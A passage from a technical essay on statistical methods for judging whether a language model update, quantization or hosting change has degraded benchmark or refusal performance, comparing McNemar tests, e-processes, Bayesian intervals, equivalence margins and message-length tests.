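where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving this for *N* shows that 80% power takes about 6.2*f*/δ² items. An 8-point fall with 14% of items discordant, as in the example, needs about 135. For a fall of a given size, more discordant items make detection harder, because the losses and gains that cancel out only add noise.

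Items on which the versions always agree use compute without helping to show which version is better, so Kübler and colleagues looked for a way to leave them out. They ran Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, ten times with some randomness on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The model got 5,604 of the questions either right every time or wrong every time. Dropping those questions removed almost half the test but kept 86% of the discordant items for one quantized version and 89% for another.

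Most developers run several benchmarks and need a single decision. Kübler and colleagues proposed three ways to combine the results:

- The **pooled test** adds up the losses and gains from every benchmark and treats them as one large test.
- The **max-drop test** divides each benchmark's net loss by the square root of its number of discordant items and takes the largest result. Simulated coin tosses then show how often chance alone would produce a maximum that large.
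- **Fisher's method** adds the logarithms of the benchmarks' separate p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. With *T* benchmarks, it compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2*T* degrees of freedom.

In simulations by Kübler and colleagues, the pooled test had the most power when the damage was spread evenly across benchmarks, and the max-drop test had the most when the damage affected a single benchmark. Fisher's method fell in between. They suggested flagging a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. Using three tests raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 5% to 15%, although the actual rate is usually lower.

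### The claim about drops of 0.3%

The case study covered 17 variants of four open models on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. For Llama-3.3 70B, Kübler and colleagues left out one benchmark because of a scoring problem, which reduced the total to 20,282. The table shows some of their results. "Lost" items are those that the original model got right and the variant got wrong, and "gained" items are the reverse.

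| Variant | Lost | Gained | Change in score (points) | Pooled p | Max-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command run again | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 8B, older chip (A100) | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights only | 577 | 549 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
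| 8B, 8-bit cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | <0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| 70B, 8-bit cache and attention | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

Running the same command twice changed the result on 331 items, with nearly equal numbers of losses and gains. None of the four theoretically lossless variants triggered an alarm. The number of items that changed predicted poorly how much the score fell. The FP8 variant of the 8B model changed the result on 2,201 items without lowering the score, while the variant with an 8-bit cache changed it on 2,283 and was clearly worse. An informal rule that ignores drops of up to 2 points would have passed both variants and the 4-bit version.

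The variant with only its weights in 8-bit form shows how the three combinations can disagree. It lost little overall, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lost 17 items and gained 4. The pooled test diluted this loss, while the max-drop test detected it. The loss could be real damage to one kind of ability or a chance result among many comparisons.

Kübler and colleagues wrote that their tests can "confidently" attribute even drops of 0.3% to real degradation. Their evidence is the last row of the table, the weakest of the alarms they discuss. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of 0.0502. Fisher's method did not reach the 0.05 threshold, and none of the three p-values would remain significant after correcting for the use of three tests, let alone for 17 variants. By their power formula, a test with 20,282 items and this much disagreement would detect a true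 drop of 0.3 points about two times in three. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 29,000 items, or about 62,000 if 9% of items were discordant, as with the smaller model. The evidence for drops of 0.6 to 0.9 points is much stronger, since three variants in that range had pooled p-values below 0.0001.

For graded scores, Kübler and colleagues replaced the coin tosses with a permutation test. It takes the difference between the two models' scores on each item, reverses the signs of these differences at random, and counts how often the average is at least as large as the real one. The test also works with repeated runs if the analyst first averages the runs of each item. Counting every run as a new item could make the p-value arbitrarily small without adding evidence. In one trial, they ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 24 times on each item of two benchmarks. A second set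 of runs scored 0.5 points higher than the first and did not trigger an alarm. Cutting the length of text the model could handle from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered the score by 7 points, with a p-value of 0.00001, the smallest that 100,000 permutations can give.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A p-value threshold guarantees a false-alarm rate only for a single test on a number of items chosen in advance. Evaluators often run items in batches instead, check the scores as they arrive and stop when the difference seems clear. Even if the true scores are equal, the running difference fluctuates, and each check is another chance for it to cross the threshold. An evaluator who stops at the first crossing reports a change that further items might have erased. With ten evenly spaced checks, a test at the 0.05 level produces a false alarm about 19% of the time. With no limit on the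 number of checks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured how repeated checking affects false claims on a simulated leaderboard. They tested six equally good models on 2,000 items and checked the ranking 200 times along the way, using standard corrections for the number of pairs. At least one false claim that one model was better than another occurred in 30% of simulations with the exact McNemar test and in 51% with a paired test based on the normal approximation. When they checked only once, at a time fixed in advance, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

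Monitoring a model in use raises a similar problem. A customer who runs a fresh test every day at the 0.05 level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month in which nothing changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 commercial model services over more than four months. Each check recorded the probabilities a service assigned to a single word or word fragment. With over half a million checks, a threshold of 0.05 would have produced some 27,000 false alarms even if no service had changed. The researchers instead required a signal at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule is sensibly strict, but nobody knows its false-alarm rate, because the providers did not disclose when they changed their models.

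One remedy is to schedule the looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied such a method, which Stuart Pocock introduced for clinical trials in 1977. With five evenly spaced looks, Pocock's original rule keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by using a threshold of about 0.016 at each. The evaluator can stop early, but only at a scheduled look.

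### Evidence that permits stopping at any time

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is easiest to understand as the result of a bet. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and, at each discordant item, stakes a quarter of their money on the old version. Their money is multiplied by 1.25 if the old version got the item right and by 0.75 if it didn't. Under the null hypothesis the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average factor is exactly 1 and the gambler cannot expect to profit.

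Each factor is an e-value, and the gambler's money is the running product of these factors, which statisticians call an e-process. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who quit at 20 dollars would leave with more, on average, than the one dollar they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939. The bound covers every moment at once, so an evaluator who reports a change only when the product reaches 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often they look and whatever makes them stop.

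In the 100-item example, the gambler ends with 1.25¹¹ × 0.75³, or 4.9 dollars. Whatever the order of the items, they could never have held more than 11.6 dollars, so they would never have reported a change. A gambler who stakes more gains faster from a large difference but loses more to noise, and the best stake depends on the unknown size of the change. Kotawala therefore averaged the results of 98 different bets, some on each version (the average is also a Bayes factor). In the example, that average is only about 3, while the mid-p is 0.035, so the freedom to stop at any time makes the test less sensitive. In Kotawala's simulations of two pairs of models, the e-process needed on average 1.8 to 2.3 times as many items as the standard formula prescribes for a single planned McNemar test.

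### The behavior-shift audit

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of this kind of betting to detect changes in a language model. The test is meant for a developer who keeps training a model and wants to know whether unrelated behavior has shifted, and for a regulator who has certified a model and can check the deployed version only by sending it prompts.

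The audit sends the same prompts to the certified and current versions and scores each answer between 0 and 1 for some behavior, such as toxicity. A small neural network bets on how the two sets of scores differ. It learns only from earlier batches of prompts, because each bet must be fixed before its outcome is known. The network can exploit any difference it finds in the pattern of scores, so the audit can detect a version that has become more toxic on some prompts and less toxic on others, even if the average score is unchanged. Users can set a tolerance, ε. The audit divides each betting factor by *e*^ε, so the product of the factors does not grow on average unless the shift exceeds the tolerance.

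Richter and colleagues tested the audit with no tolerance on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning and saved ten altered versions of each. They then ran the audit 48 times on every altered version, with up to 2,000 prompts each time. It detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that differed more. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. They repeated that comparison only 24 times per model, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence for the low rate than the experiment is. The detection rates probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because deliberately removing a model's safety training is a much bigger change than most updates.

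### Sequential evaluation in 2026

Several groups extended these methods in 2026, mostly to save computing time or to make leaderboards more reliable. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) includes a test of a candidate model against an incumbent, which is the closest case to a model update. It divides HellaSwag into ten groups of items and runs a separate e-process on each, so the test can detect an improvement limited to some kinds of item. Its main comparison is between GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 125M, which is about a tenth of the size. Their scores differed by 22.8 points, far more than most developers would expect from an update.

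Khosravi and Huo's method ranks many models at once. It keeps a gambler's account for each ordered pair of models and rejects a possible ranking when the average of the accounts that contradict it grows too large. In the simulation with 200 looks, it made a false claim in only 1.6% of runs. They also applied it to the recorded answers of 395 models. Halfway through MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it had confirmed 86% of the true differences between pairs of models, but only half of those among the top twenty, whose scores were close together. On the smaller ARC-Challenge benchmark, it had confirmed almost none of the differences among the top twenty halfway through, and 82% by the end. Successive versions of one model are often as close as those top twenty, so an evaluator should not count on stopping early.

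The disadvantage of continuous monitoring was smaller here than in Kotawala's simulations. With a single planned look halfway through, the method matched or beat the best conventional procedure on five of six benchmarks. Kotawala assumed an endless supply of items, whereas Khosravi and Huo's benchmarks were finite, so as testing went on, fewer items remained that could reverse a lead.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, define a model's true score differently, as its expected average over repeated runs on exactly the items in the benchmark. Under this definition, betting item by item can raise false alarms too often. Suppose a new version is better on the first half of the items and equally worse on the second half. Its average is unchanged, but a gambler who bets on it from the start could reach 20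 dollars before the second half begins. Khosravi and Huo avoid this by randomizing the order of items before the evaluation. Gao and colleagues look at the results only after each complete run and make the stake on each block of items proportional to its share of the benchmark.

They ran ten open models 20 times on each of four benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 9 of the 20 single-run rankings differed from the ranking based on all 20 runs. Their method confirmed a difference in 41 of the 45 model pairs after two complete runs, while the best alternative with the same guarantee needed six. They also split each model's 20 runs into two groups of ten and compared the groups as if they were different models. In this comparison, an item-by-item method adapted from earlier work produced more false differences than theirs did.

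Other work tracks a single model's score with a confidence interval that stays valid however often the evaluator updates it. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a system that chooses the most informative items and predicts the results on the rest. The system reached a target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than competing methods. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that choosing items uniformly at random sometimes worked better than more elaborate rules, partly because those rules rely on predictions that may be wrong.

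### An update that passes

The main objection to these tests, raised by advocates of message length, is that no p-value can support the claim that nothing changed. Kübler and colleagues acknowledged that a model that barely passes may still be slightly worse, and Kotawala warned against treating an unresolved comparison as a tie.

The problem is severe when tests are small. A one-sided exact test at the 0.05 level cannot detect a fall unless the new version fails at least five items that the old version passed, even if it gains none. If Moonshot's hacking test had 21 tasks, the net loss of two tasks could not have produced a p-value below 0.25. A developer who wants an update to pass therefore has an incentive to run fewer items.

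Statisticians reply with equivalence and non-inferiority tests. The null hypothesis in an equivalence test is that the score changed by at least a stated margin, and in a non-inferiority test it is that the score fell by at least that margin, so the developer needs strong data to pass. The fixed error rate limits how often a version that is worse by that margin passes, but someone still has to choose the margin.

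## The case for estimating the size of the change

To choose a margin, a developer has to decide how large a change would matter, and supporters of estimation would start with that question. They would argue that further training alters so many of a model's parameters that its true score almost certainly moves, if only by a hundredth of a point, so there is little use in testing the null hypothesis of no change. On this view, the developer should estimate how far the score moved, state how uncertain the estimate is, and judge whether a change of that size matters.

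Benavoli, Corani and colleagues made this argument in *Time for a Change* (2016) about comparing classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. They wrote that no two classifiers are exactly equally accurate, so a researcher with enough data can always reject the null hypothesis. When they compared two classifiers on one data set, the p-value was 0.077 with 15 results and 0.048 with 100. The second result is statistically significant, yet the true difference was almost certainly under one percentage point. Large AI evaluations have the same problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which examines what language models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials, so even an effect far too small to matter could be statistically significant.

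### Paired and clustered standard errors

For a paired comparison, Miller calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences by √*n*. In the 100-item example, with 11 items lost and 3 gained, the standard deviation is 0.367, so the fall of 8 points has a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 6.0 for separate samples. The 95% interval for the fall is therefore 1 to 15 points, rather than −4 to 20. The new version is probably worse. Unlike a p-value near 0.05, the interval also shows that the loss could be too small to notice or large enough to stop a release.

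Pairing helps most when the models are similar, as successive versions usually are. In one example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing the results and averaging over repeated answers cut the noise to between a third and a sixth of its original level.

Miller advised against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness in a model's answers. In Miller's example, the model's chances of getting true-or-false items right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes a certain success and every chance below it a certain failure. The total variance stays the same, but all of it now comes from the choice of items, so repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

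Items also come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions wrong. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this by adding the products of the deviations for every pair of items in the same group. For an Anthropic model on DROP, it was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. On MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in different languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary standard error. An analyst should apply the same correction to paired differences, because an update that makes a model worse at Swahili will make it get many items wrong at once.

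These formulas can also be used to calculate how many items an evaluation needs. Miller's example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores and no randomness in the answers. Detecting a 3-point difference four times in five then takes about 969 independent items. In a noisier example with 198 items, running each item ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

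In August 2026, Mandujano Reyes extended Miller's method to any number of models. The extension treats each result as the sum of an overall average, the effects of the model and the item's difficulty, and leftover noise. With two models, it reproduces Miller's paired analysis. Mandujano Reyes applied it to six open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, which scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 MMLU-Pro items. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly, and three still did after a correction for multiple comparisons. A first analysis accounted for the 14 subjects but not for individual items, and its standard error for a difference was 1.57 points, about the same as without pairing. Accounting for items as well reduced it to 1.30.

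Two of the six were successive versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, 0.1 and 0.2, which scored 23.8% and 27.8%. With that standard error, the 95% interval for the improvement is roughly 1.5 to 6.5 points. Even 1,497 items are too few to tell whether the gain was modest or substantial.

### Intervals for small tests

All these intervals rely on the bell curve, and Bowyer and colleagues measured how inaccurate that makes them on small tests. They drew 100 true scores at random between 0 and 100%. For each, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and counted how often various intervals contained the true score. With 100 items, the standard 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should, and it did worse with fewer items.

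A simple Bayesian interval did much better. If a version gets *S* of *n* items right, and every true score was equally plausible beforehand, the posterior distribution of its true score is

Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *n* − *S*),

a curve that lies entirely between 0 and 1. For 19 right answers out of 20, the central 95% of this curve runs from 76% to 99%, whereas the usual interval extends past 100%. The Wilson interval, a frequentist method from 1927, also performed well, so an analyst can get a sound interval for a single score without adopting a prior.

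When two versions answer the same items, none of the non-Bayesian methods that Bowyer and colleagues tried was reliable on small tests. Their Bayesian model has three unknowns: the two versions' true scores and a correlation. For each item, the model draws a pair of numbers from a two-dimensional bell curve with that correlation, and a version gets the item right if its number is above zero. The curve is centered so that each version's chance of success equals its true score. To fit the model, a computer draws 10,000 combinations of the three unknowns from the prior, weights each by the probability it gives to the observed two-by-two table of right and wrong answers, and resamples them in proportion to their weights. The differences between the two true scores in the resampled combinations approximate the posterior distribution of the change.

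A simpler model is enough for the 100-item example. In it, every division of the items among the table's four cells is equally plausible before the results are seen. A new calculation with this model gives an average fall of 7.7 points, a 95% interval from about half a point to 15 points, and a 98% probability that the true score fell.

The simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian intervals, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true scores from the same prior that the intervals assume. They therefore repeated the simulations with true scores that were not drawn from that prior. For a single score, the Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, but this problem shrank as items were added. For paired comparisons, the Bayesian intervals did better than the standard ones as the two true scores moved apart, but the two methods performed about equally well when the scores were equal,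 which is closer to the situation in most updates.

Their prior also describes updates poorly, because it treats the two versions' true scores as unrelated, which implies an average gap of 33 points between them. A prior that wide would strongly affect message-length odds but has much less effect on an estimate, because with 100 items the data largely determine where the posterior lies. This is one of the best reasons for a developer with no defensible prior to prefer estimation.

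### Hierarchical models

An evaluation often covers several subjects, some with only a few items. Separate estimates for each subject are noisy, and a single overall estimate hides the differences between subjects. A hierarchical model treats the subjects' true scores as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with the scores. This method, called partial pooling, moves the estimate for a subject with few items towards the average and hardly changes the estimate for a subject with thousands.

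In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute presented software for hierarchical models, with particular attention to evaluations that yield fewer than 20 results. They called Miller's recommendations a starting point but objected that the methods need 20 to 30 results in every group, when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. The average over all items is 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model put the overall score midway between the two domain scores, with a wide interval because they were so far apart.

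An analyst could use the same structure to estimate how much an update changed the results in each subject. Partial pooling would produce fewer spurious changes in small subjects, but it would also shrink the estimates of real changes. For example, if an update damages refusals on one small topic and leaves the others alone, partial pooling will pull the estimate for that topic towards zero.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical estimate of how much extra reasoning helps was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the estimate from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of items. Some of that stability comes directly from partial pooling, and a stable estimate can still be wrong. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*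 (2026) used Bayesian methods to estimate how much of the variation in agents' scores is due to the underlying model. On several benchmarks the 95% interval reached zero, so the data were compatible with no difference between the models.

Luettgau and colleagues also proposed a way to show that two models perform equally well. The analyst calculates a 95% interval for each model's score, and the models count as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely within the wider one. This rule is unreliable for small tests. If two versions each get 9 of 10 items right, their intervals are identical, so they count as equivalent even though each interval is more than 35 points wide. The rule doesn't specify how large a difference would matter.

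### A margin for "no worse than before"

Benavoli and colleagues ask the analyst to choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. They call the range within that margin the region of practical equivalence. The posterior distribution gives three probabilities: that the new version is worse by more than the margin, that the two are practically equivalent, and that the new version is better by more than the margin. They suggested a margin of one point for classifiers, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used the same margin to compare ways of combining human and AI judgments.

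Suppose the 100 items are requests for dangerous help, and the right answer is to refuse. Before running the test, the developer decides that the refusal rate must not fall by more than 5 percentage points. The table applies the four-cell model to the original result, to a result with no net change, and to the same percentages on 1,000 items. In every row, the versions disagree on 14% of items.

| Result | Fell by more than 5 points | Changed by 5 points or less | Rose by more than 5 points |
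|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 80% to 72% | 76% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 100 items, 80% to 80% | 9% | 81% | 9% |
| 1,000 items, 80% to 72% | 99.5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 items, 80% to 80% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

If "no worse than before" means a fall of no more than 5 points, its probability is the sum of the last two columns, which is 24% for the original result and 91% when the scores are identical. For identical scores, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 1 on both 100 and 1,000 items, even though the evidence of safety is far stronger with 1,000.

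Benavoli and colleagues draw a conclusion when its probability exceeds 95%. They justify this threshold by supposing that a wrong conclusion is 20 times as bad as no conclusion, so drawing one is worthwhile only when the chance of error is below 1 in 20. This treats all wrong conclusions as equally bad, which they seldom are for safety. If releasing a damaged version is ten times as bad as holding back a sound one, the developer should hold the update back whenever the probability of an unacceptable fall exceeds 1 in 11. By that standard, even the version with an unchanged score on 100 items is borderline.

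The Bayesian analysis covered 540 comparisons of classifiers. A t-test adapted to the data found no significant difference in 341 of them, and the Bayesian analysis classed 74 of those as practically equivalent. Forty of the 74 came from comparing a decision tree with a slightly modified version of itself, the closest parallel to a model update. Of the 199 significant differences, the Bayesian analysis found 142 large enough to matter, left 51 undecided and classed 6 as practically equivalent.

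Frequentists can use the same margin. As *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains, an equivalence test at the 5% level passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin on both sides. A non-inferiority test checks only the side that represents a loss. The 90% interval for the fall is 2 to 14 points for the original result and −6 to 6 for identical scores, so with a 5-point margin the new version would fail both tests in either case. The power formula that Kübler and colleagues derived for detecting a fall also gives the number of items needed. If the versions disagree on 14% of items and the true score has not changed, the new version needs about 350 items for an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, and about 2,200 with a 2-point margin.

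Choosing the margin is the hard part. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) defends its margin by comparing it with margins used in medicine, including one from a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The trial's margin was 8 percentage points, and the 90% interval for the difference was −3.8 to 3.9. But a developer can learn little about how many extra dangerous answers are tolerable from a margin that doctors accept for one treatment. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* used a margin of 2 points, partly because its paired comparisons could not support a smaller one, and advised a smaller margin where a wrong action would be very harmful.

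The analyst also has to fix the margin before seeing the data. Identical scores on 100 items rule out a fall of more than about 6 points, and an analyst who had not fixed a margin could then claim that 6 points had always been acceptable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which studies version changes in AI models that grade other models' work, calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and does not treat them as proof of equivalence. *SELU* (2025), a benchmark of software-engineering language, shows the problem with letting the margin depend on the data. It sets the region of practical equivalence at a tenth of the observed effect size, so the more two models differ, the larger the difference that counts as equivalent. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) uses e-values to allow margins chosen after seeing the data while still controlling errors.

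Small losses can also add up. If five successive updates each lower the refusal rate by 4 points, each new version is within a 5-point margin of the previous one, but the last version's refusal rate is 20 points below the original's. A developer can guard against this by comparing each new version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous release.

### When exact equality is plausible

Advocates of message length can reply that the null hypothesis is sometimes true. When a provider says that a hosted model is unchanged, or has only moved it to a different chip, the true difference may well be exactly zero, and customers want to check that claim. The estimates above can never support it, because they spread the prior smoothly over all possible changes and so give any single value, including zero, no probability before or after the test.

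Allowing for the possibility that the model did not change can alter the conclusion substantially. Suppose a customer obtains the 100-item results from a hosted model on two dates, and initially thought it 90% likely that the provider was truthful in saying the model was unchanged. If the model is unchanged, an 11-to-3 split of the 14 discordant items has a probability of 2.2%. If the model changed and every split was equally plausible, the probability is 1 in 15, or 6.7%. The Bayes factor of 3 in favor of a change raises the odds of a change from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Using the same data and the same prior on the split, the four-cell model gave a 98% probability that the score fell, because it left out the possibility of no change.

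Their other point is that a release decision is a choice between a few actions, and a comparison of hypotheses leads directly to one. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, set out the reasoning. Let *q* be the prior probability of a change, and suppose that a false alarm is *k* times as costly as a missed change. If true effects vary from case to case as the priors assume, the policy with the lowest average cost is to report a change when the Bayes factor exceeds

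*k*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

If *q* is 10% and the two possible errors are equally bad, the threshold is 9, and the customer's Bayes factor of 3 is well below it. This is a sound argument for comparing hypotheses, but neither hypothesis has to be exact equality. A developer can just as easily weigh the harm of misjudging whether the change exceeds a 5-point margin.

The two approaches also perform about equally well when they are held to the same error rate. Campbell and Gustafson simulated 25,000 data sets in each of 1,836 scenarios and adjusted every method to have the same maximum rate of false claims of equivalence. Bayes factors, regions of practical equivalence and the best frequentist equivalence test then detected true equivalence almost equally often. Without the adjustment, the methods behaved very differently. An earlier study of the same methods found that the usual Bayes factor thresholds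 of 3 and 10 wrongly declared equivalence more than 60% of the time when the margin was narrow.

The choice therefore depends on what the developer or customer needs to know. Exact equality is a reasonable hypothesis when someone claims that nothing changed, but not after retraining. Given enough items, a message-length test will favor a change however small the true difference is. Makalic and Schmidt's test compares exact equality with a change of any size. To test whether a model is "no worse than before", an analyst would have to replace the null hypothesis with a range of acceptable changes and choose a prior within that range.

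## Whether a message-length difference is calibrated evidence

In the 100-item example, the message-length test gave odds of 3.2 to 1 that the score had not changed. Whether those odds are "calibrated" depends on which of three guarantees the word refers to. Campbell and Gustafson call a procedure calibrated if its threshold has been adjusted to give a chosen false-alarm rate. In *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020) use the word for odds that match how often the favored hypothesis is right. Among all the comparisons in which an analyst states odds of 3 to 1, that hypothesis should be right three times as often as it is wrong. The third guarantee limits how often the evidence is misleading, so that when the score has not changed, odds of 20 to 1 for a change occur at most one time in 20.

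The message-length t-test has no fixed false-alarm rate. Its odds are correct on average only if its prior describes the updates that developers actually make. For normally distributed scores, the test very nearly satisfies the bound. Converting the message lengths into a Bayes factor makes all three results easier to see.

### The gap of 0.126 nits

A Bayes factor averages over the parameters, while an MML message names one set of values. The Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior distribution as a bell curve around its peak, connects the two. For a hypothesis with *k* parameters, it gives the averaged probability of the data, *m*(*y*), as

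ln *m*(*y*) ≈ ln *h*(θ) + ln *f*(*y* | θ) + (*k*/2) ln 2π − ½ ln *J*(θ).

The MML87 codelength contains the same prior, fit and precision terms with the opposite signs. Adding the two expressions cancels them and leaves

codelength + ln *m*(*y*) ≈ (*k*/2) ln(2π*e*κ),

where κ is the quantization constant for *k* parameters. This is how much longer the message is than the shortest one that the averaged probability would allow. The excess arises because the message singles out one rounded value when several neighboring values would have served almost as well.

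With the constants that Makalic and Schmidt give, the excess is 0.314 nits for the two parameters of the null hypothesis and 0.441 nits for the three parameters of the alternative. The difference is 0.126 nits, so

log odds of a change by message length ≈ log Bayes factor − 0.126.

The message-length test therefore very slightly favors "no change". Makalic and Schmidt do not state this relation, but their results agree with it. They require a Bayes factor above 1.87, or a message-length advantage of at least log 1.65, to bring the false-alarm rate down to 0.05. The ratio of these two thresholds is 1.13, and its logarithm is about 0.126. In the 100-item example, the Bayes factor with the default prior favors no change by 2.9 to 1, compared with 3.2 to 1 by message length. The gap there is closer to 0.10 nits because the Laplace approximation is not exact.

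For a comparison of two means, then, the message-length odds are effectively a Bayes factor, and any proven result about the calibration of Bayes factors applies to them with a small correction.

### The false-alarm rate

Makalic and Schmidt report that choosing the hypothesis with the shorter message gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.10. They report about the same rate for the Bayes factor of Gronau and colleagues when any value above 1 counts as a change. After the two corrections, they found the false-alarm rates of the message-length test, the Bayes factor and the ordinary t-test virtually indistinguishable.

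Makalic and Schmidt say that this result holds for all effect sizes between 0.1 and 2, which is puzzling because a false alarm can happen only when the effect size is exactly zero. They also do not say how large the groups were or which prior they used, and the false alarm rate depends on both.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose that the standard deviation is known and that the prior on the effect size is a normal distribution centered on zero with variance *g*. With *n* items per version, let *N* = *n*/2 and let *z* be the observed difference divided by its standard error. The formula that Gronau and colleagues give for normal priors then reduces to

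Bayes factor = (1 + *Ng*)^(−1/2) × exp[(*z*²/2) × *Ng*/(1 + *Ng*)].

It exceeds 1 when

*z*² > (1 + 1/(*Ng*)) × ln(1 + *Ng*).

The threshold on the right-hand side grows roughly as the logarithm of *n*, the number of items. If nothing has changed, *z* has the same distribution whatever the size of the test, so false alarms become rarer as *n* grows.

The table gives new calculations for this case with *g* = 1, and for the message-length t-test with the default Cauchy prior (scale 0.707) and normally distributed scores. The fourth column applies Makalic and Schmidt's correction of log 1.65, or 0.50 nits.

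| Items per version | False alarms, Bayes factor above 1 | False alarms, shorter message wins | False alarms, shorter by 0.50 nits | Bayes factor that would give 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 11% | 4.5% | 2.0 |
| 50 | 6.6% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.92 |
| 500 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.43 |

Makalic and Schmidt's figure of 0.10 fits groups of 10 to 20, and their correction for 0.05 fits groups of about 10. Neither suits an evaluation with hundreds of items. The last column shows that, under the normal prior with 500 items per version, an analyst who insists on a 5% false-alarm rate has to report a change even when the Bayes factor is more than 2 to 1 against a change.

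Makalic and Schmidt's test for a correlation shows the same decline in their own simulations. When the true correlation was zero, the test wrongly detected a correlation in 5.1% of samples of 15 and 3.7% of samples of 30. Fisher's z test, a standard method, stayed close to its nominal rate, at 5.5% and 5.3%. The stricter test was also less sensitive, detecting a true correlation of 0.5 in 51% of samples of 15, compared with 56% for Fisher's test.

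Other priors require quite different thresholds. In *A frequentist two-sample test based on Bayesian model selection*, Berkes and Fiser (2011) simulated 100,000 data sets at each of several sample sizes, with no difference between the two groups. They compared the null hypothesis with two alternatives, one with equal variances and one with unequal variances, and took the larger Bayes factor. This exceeded the conventional threshold of 3 in 22% of data sets with 3 observations per group and in 15% of those with 100. The threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 19.8 to 7.7 over the same range.

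These thresholds are much higher than Makalic and Schmidt's because Berkes and Fiser centered their priors on the observed means and narrowed them as the data grew, which made the alternative hypothesis fit the data too easily. An analyst therefore cannot use a threshold from one Bayesian test in another.

Makalic and Schmidt's standard for a substantial preference, 2.3 nits, is far stricter than any of the corrections above. With the default prior, it gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% for 10 to 100 items per version, but it also reduces the test's power. If an update lowers the true score from 90% to 80% and each version answers 100 items, the message-length test reaches 2.3 nits in favor of a change only about 15% of the time. An ordinary t-test at the 0.05 level detects the same fall about half the time. For a test of refusals or other safety behavior, such a low false-alarm rate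 probably doesn't justify missing so many real changes.

### The width of the prior

Widening the prior on the effect size lowers its density near zero, where most estimates lie. If the prior is already wide compared with both the estimated effect and its standard error, making it ten times wider divides that density by about ten. This lengthens the message that allows for a change by about ln 10, or 2.3 nits. The analyst can therefore shift the message-length difference by the full recommended threshold without any new results.

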